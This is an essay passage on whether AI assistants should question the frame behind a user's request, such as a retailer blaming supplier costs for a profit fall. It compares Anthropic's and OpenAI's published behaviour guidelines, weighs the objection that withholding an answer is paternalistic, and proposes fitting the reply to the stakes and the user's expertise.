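*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, an experiment published by Danry and colleagues in 2023, gave a better result for questions. People judged more accurately whether a reason supported a claim when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated the explanation outright. Those questions concerned a particular step in an argument, whereas BIT's reflective chatbot used general prompts. For the retailer, "Can a 2 million rise in costs explain a 6 million fall in profit?" is likely to be more useful than "What are you assuming?" But an assistant can ask the more specific question only if it has the figures and has noticed the gap, in which case it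 could also point out the gap directly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The companies that train AI models have published how they want the models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic expects the document to change over time.

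Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code and has no wish to learn how to write it. Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not encourage reliance that is against the person's real interest. It should also consider the final goal behind the user's literal request. A programmer who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. By the same reasoning, if a manager asks how to save 2 million on supplies and mentions a new product line, Claude should ask about the product line, because the manager's final goal is presumably to restore profit.

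It is harder to judge whether people would, on reflection, endorse relying on Claude for a frame than for code. A programmer can decide in advance to leave the coding to Claude and will see whether the program runs. The retailer's managers don't know what the cost frame left out, and if they did, they would not endorse relying on it.

OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), forbids models from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or the omission of viewpoints. A separate rule forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Both rules are about intent. A model that leaves out the new product line because that explanation is rare in its training text has no agenda and withholds nothing on purpose, but it leaves the manager with the same incomplete frame as a deliberate omission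 would.

OpenAI's rule on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate fits the case better. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it among the rules in the February 2025 version. OpenAI classed it as a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, which the context of a conversation can override even if the user never mentions the rule. The rule against sycophancy is one level higher, so only an explicit instruction can override it. A manager who writes "quick answer please" may therefore unintentionally stop the assistant from stating its assumptions.

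OpenAI also wants the assistant to be a "firm sounding board" that will challenge a user's thinking. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help with a question like "Our costs are too high, so how can we save 2 million?", although the stated premise there is true. The unstated belief that costs explain the fall in profit is unsupported, and a model has to infer that the user holds this belief before it can question it.

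### Whether deployed models behave this way

Neither company claims that its models fully follow these documents. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to report the differences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a public framework and a target, "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

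There is little independent evidence on strategic questions. The study that gave four models flawed business instructions tested models from 2025, which predate the constitution and the latest version of the Spec. A researcher could test current models against the published norms by counting how often they state the assumption a diagnosis depends on, first without any prompting and then after a request for a short answer.

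OpenAI's product updates could make an AI's frame both harder and easier to question. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant, a model for everyday conversation, now used fewer unnecessary caveats. Two days later, it announced that GPT-5.4 Thinking could show a plan before its full answer, so that users can redirect it partway through. Fewer caveats make a reply easier to read, but the caveat "this assumes the new line broke even" is the most important sentence in the reply to the manager. A visible plan might help the manager notice that every step concerns suppliers.

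### Whether holding back an answer is paternalistic

The main objection to this approach is that an assistant should not decide that an adult must think harder before getting an answer. An expert may already have a frame and want something else. One participant in the friction study had settled on an argument and wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts", but the chatbot kept asking questions. Others got around the obstacles. When one chatbot required prompts of at least 20 words, a participant added repeated letters to reach the minimum. Delay also harms people with little time the most, as the essays on polluted water showed.

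The developers' documents support the objection. Anthropic writes that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe and that paternalism is disrespectful. OpenAI's rule on withholding information counts against an assistant that only asks questions. If a model has good reason to think that the new product line is losing money but only asks "What do you think the cause is?", it withholds what the manager needs to know.

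However, people's preferences are a poor guide to which replies help them. In the experiment on meals, the more protective designs tended to be less popular. A manager who asks for a cause has also not chosen to exclude other causes. Adding them gives the manager more options, which is hard to call paternalistic.

The objection therefore applies fully to only one of the four replies, the one that asks a question before giving any answer. Replies that offer rival frames, or recommend one frame with a test, give an answer immediately. They take longer to read than a bare diagnosis, and someone who reads forty of them a day may start to skip the assumptions, which is a good reason to state only the most important one. An assistant can also ask its question without withholding the answer, for example by inviting the manager to write down a guess before reading on.

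### Fitting the reply to the stakes and the user

The right reply depends on the question, and the stakes are the easiest thing to adjust for. Checking the frame is worthwhile if the chance that it prevents a mistake, multiplied by the cost of the mistake, exceeds the cost of the check. Suppose a check costs 1,000 in staff time and has a 1 percent chance of exposing a frame that would lose the retailer 2 million a year. The check is worth 20,000 in the first year alone. For a shop manager ordering umbrellas, even a 10 percent chance of avoiding a mistake that costs 200 is worth only 20, so the assistant should just suggest how many to order. These probabilities are guesses, but the stakes differ so much that rough guesses are enough.

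Expertise is harder to adjust for, because the assistant rarely knows who is asking. Newcomers who have no view of the problem gain little from being asked for one. They would learn more from rival frames, each with a sentence on how that cause reduces profit. Experts don't need those explanations, but they still need to know what evidence would show which frame is right, since they can get stuck on a good-enough first idea, as the chess players did. An experienced retailer who would probably reject an absurd diagnosis is still quite likely to accept a plausible one such as "supplier costs".

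Users can also say what kind of help they want. Several participants in the friction study asked for a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct help. Chen and Gero cite ChatGPT's Study Mode, which OpenAI introduced in July 2025 to take learners through a problem step by step, as a sign of demand for friction that people can turn on and off. But people must notice that they need an optional aid. In a further BIT group, people could open the standard chatbot or ignore it. Their anchoring effect fell to about 10,000, but outcome bias and the sunk-cost effect did not fall significantly. People may know they are guessing about births but not know that bad luck is affecting their choice of route. A wrong frame is more like the choice of route, because the person who holds it sees no reason to ask for help.

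A firm can address this by setting how the assistant responds to its staff by default. Anthropic and OpenAI both let businesses that build on their models change how the assistant normally responds. The retailer could instruct its assistant to answer any question about a change in results with at least two possible causes and a figure that would distinguish them. The managers would make that choice once, when nobody was under pressure, and anyone could still ask for a shorter reply.

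Even a short reply can include a way to test the diagnosis. If a manager writes, "one line only, I'm going into a meeting", the assistant could answer, "Probably supplier costs, unless the new line lost money." The diagnosis is still wrong, but the manager now knows which figure to ask for in the meeting.
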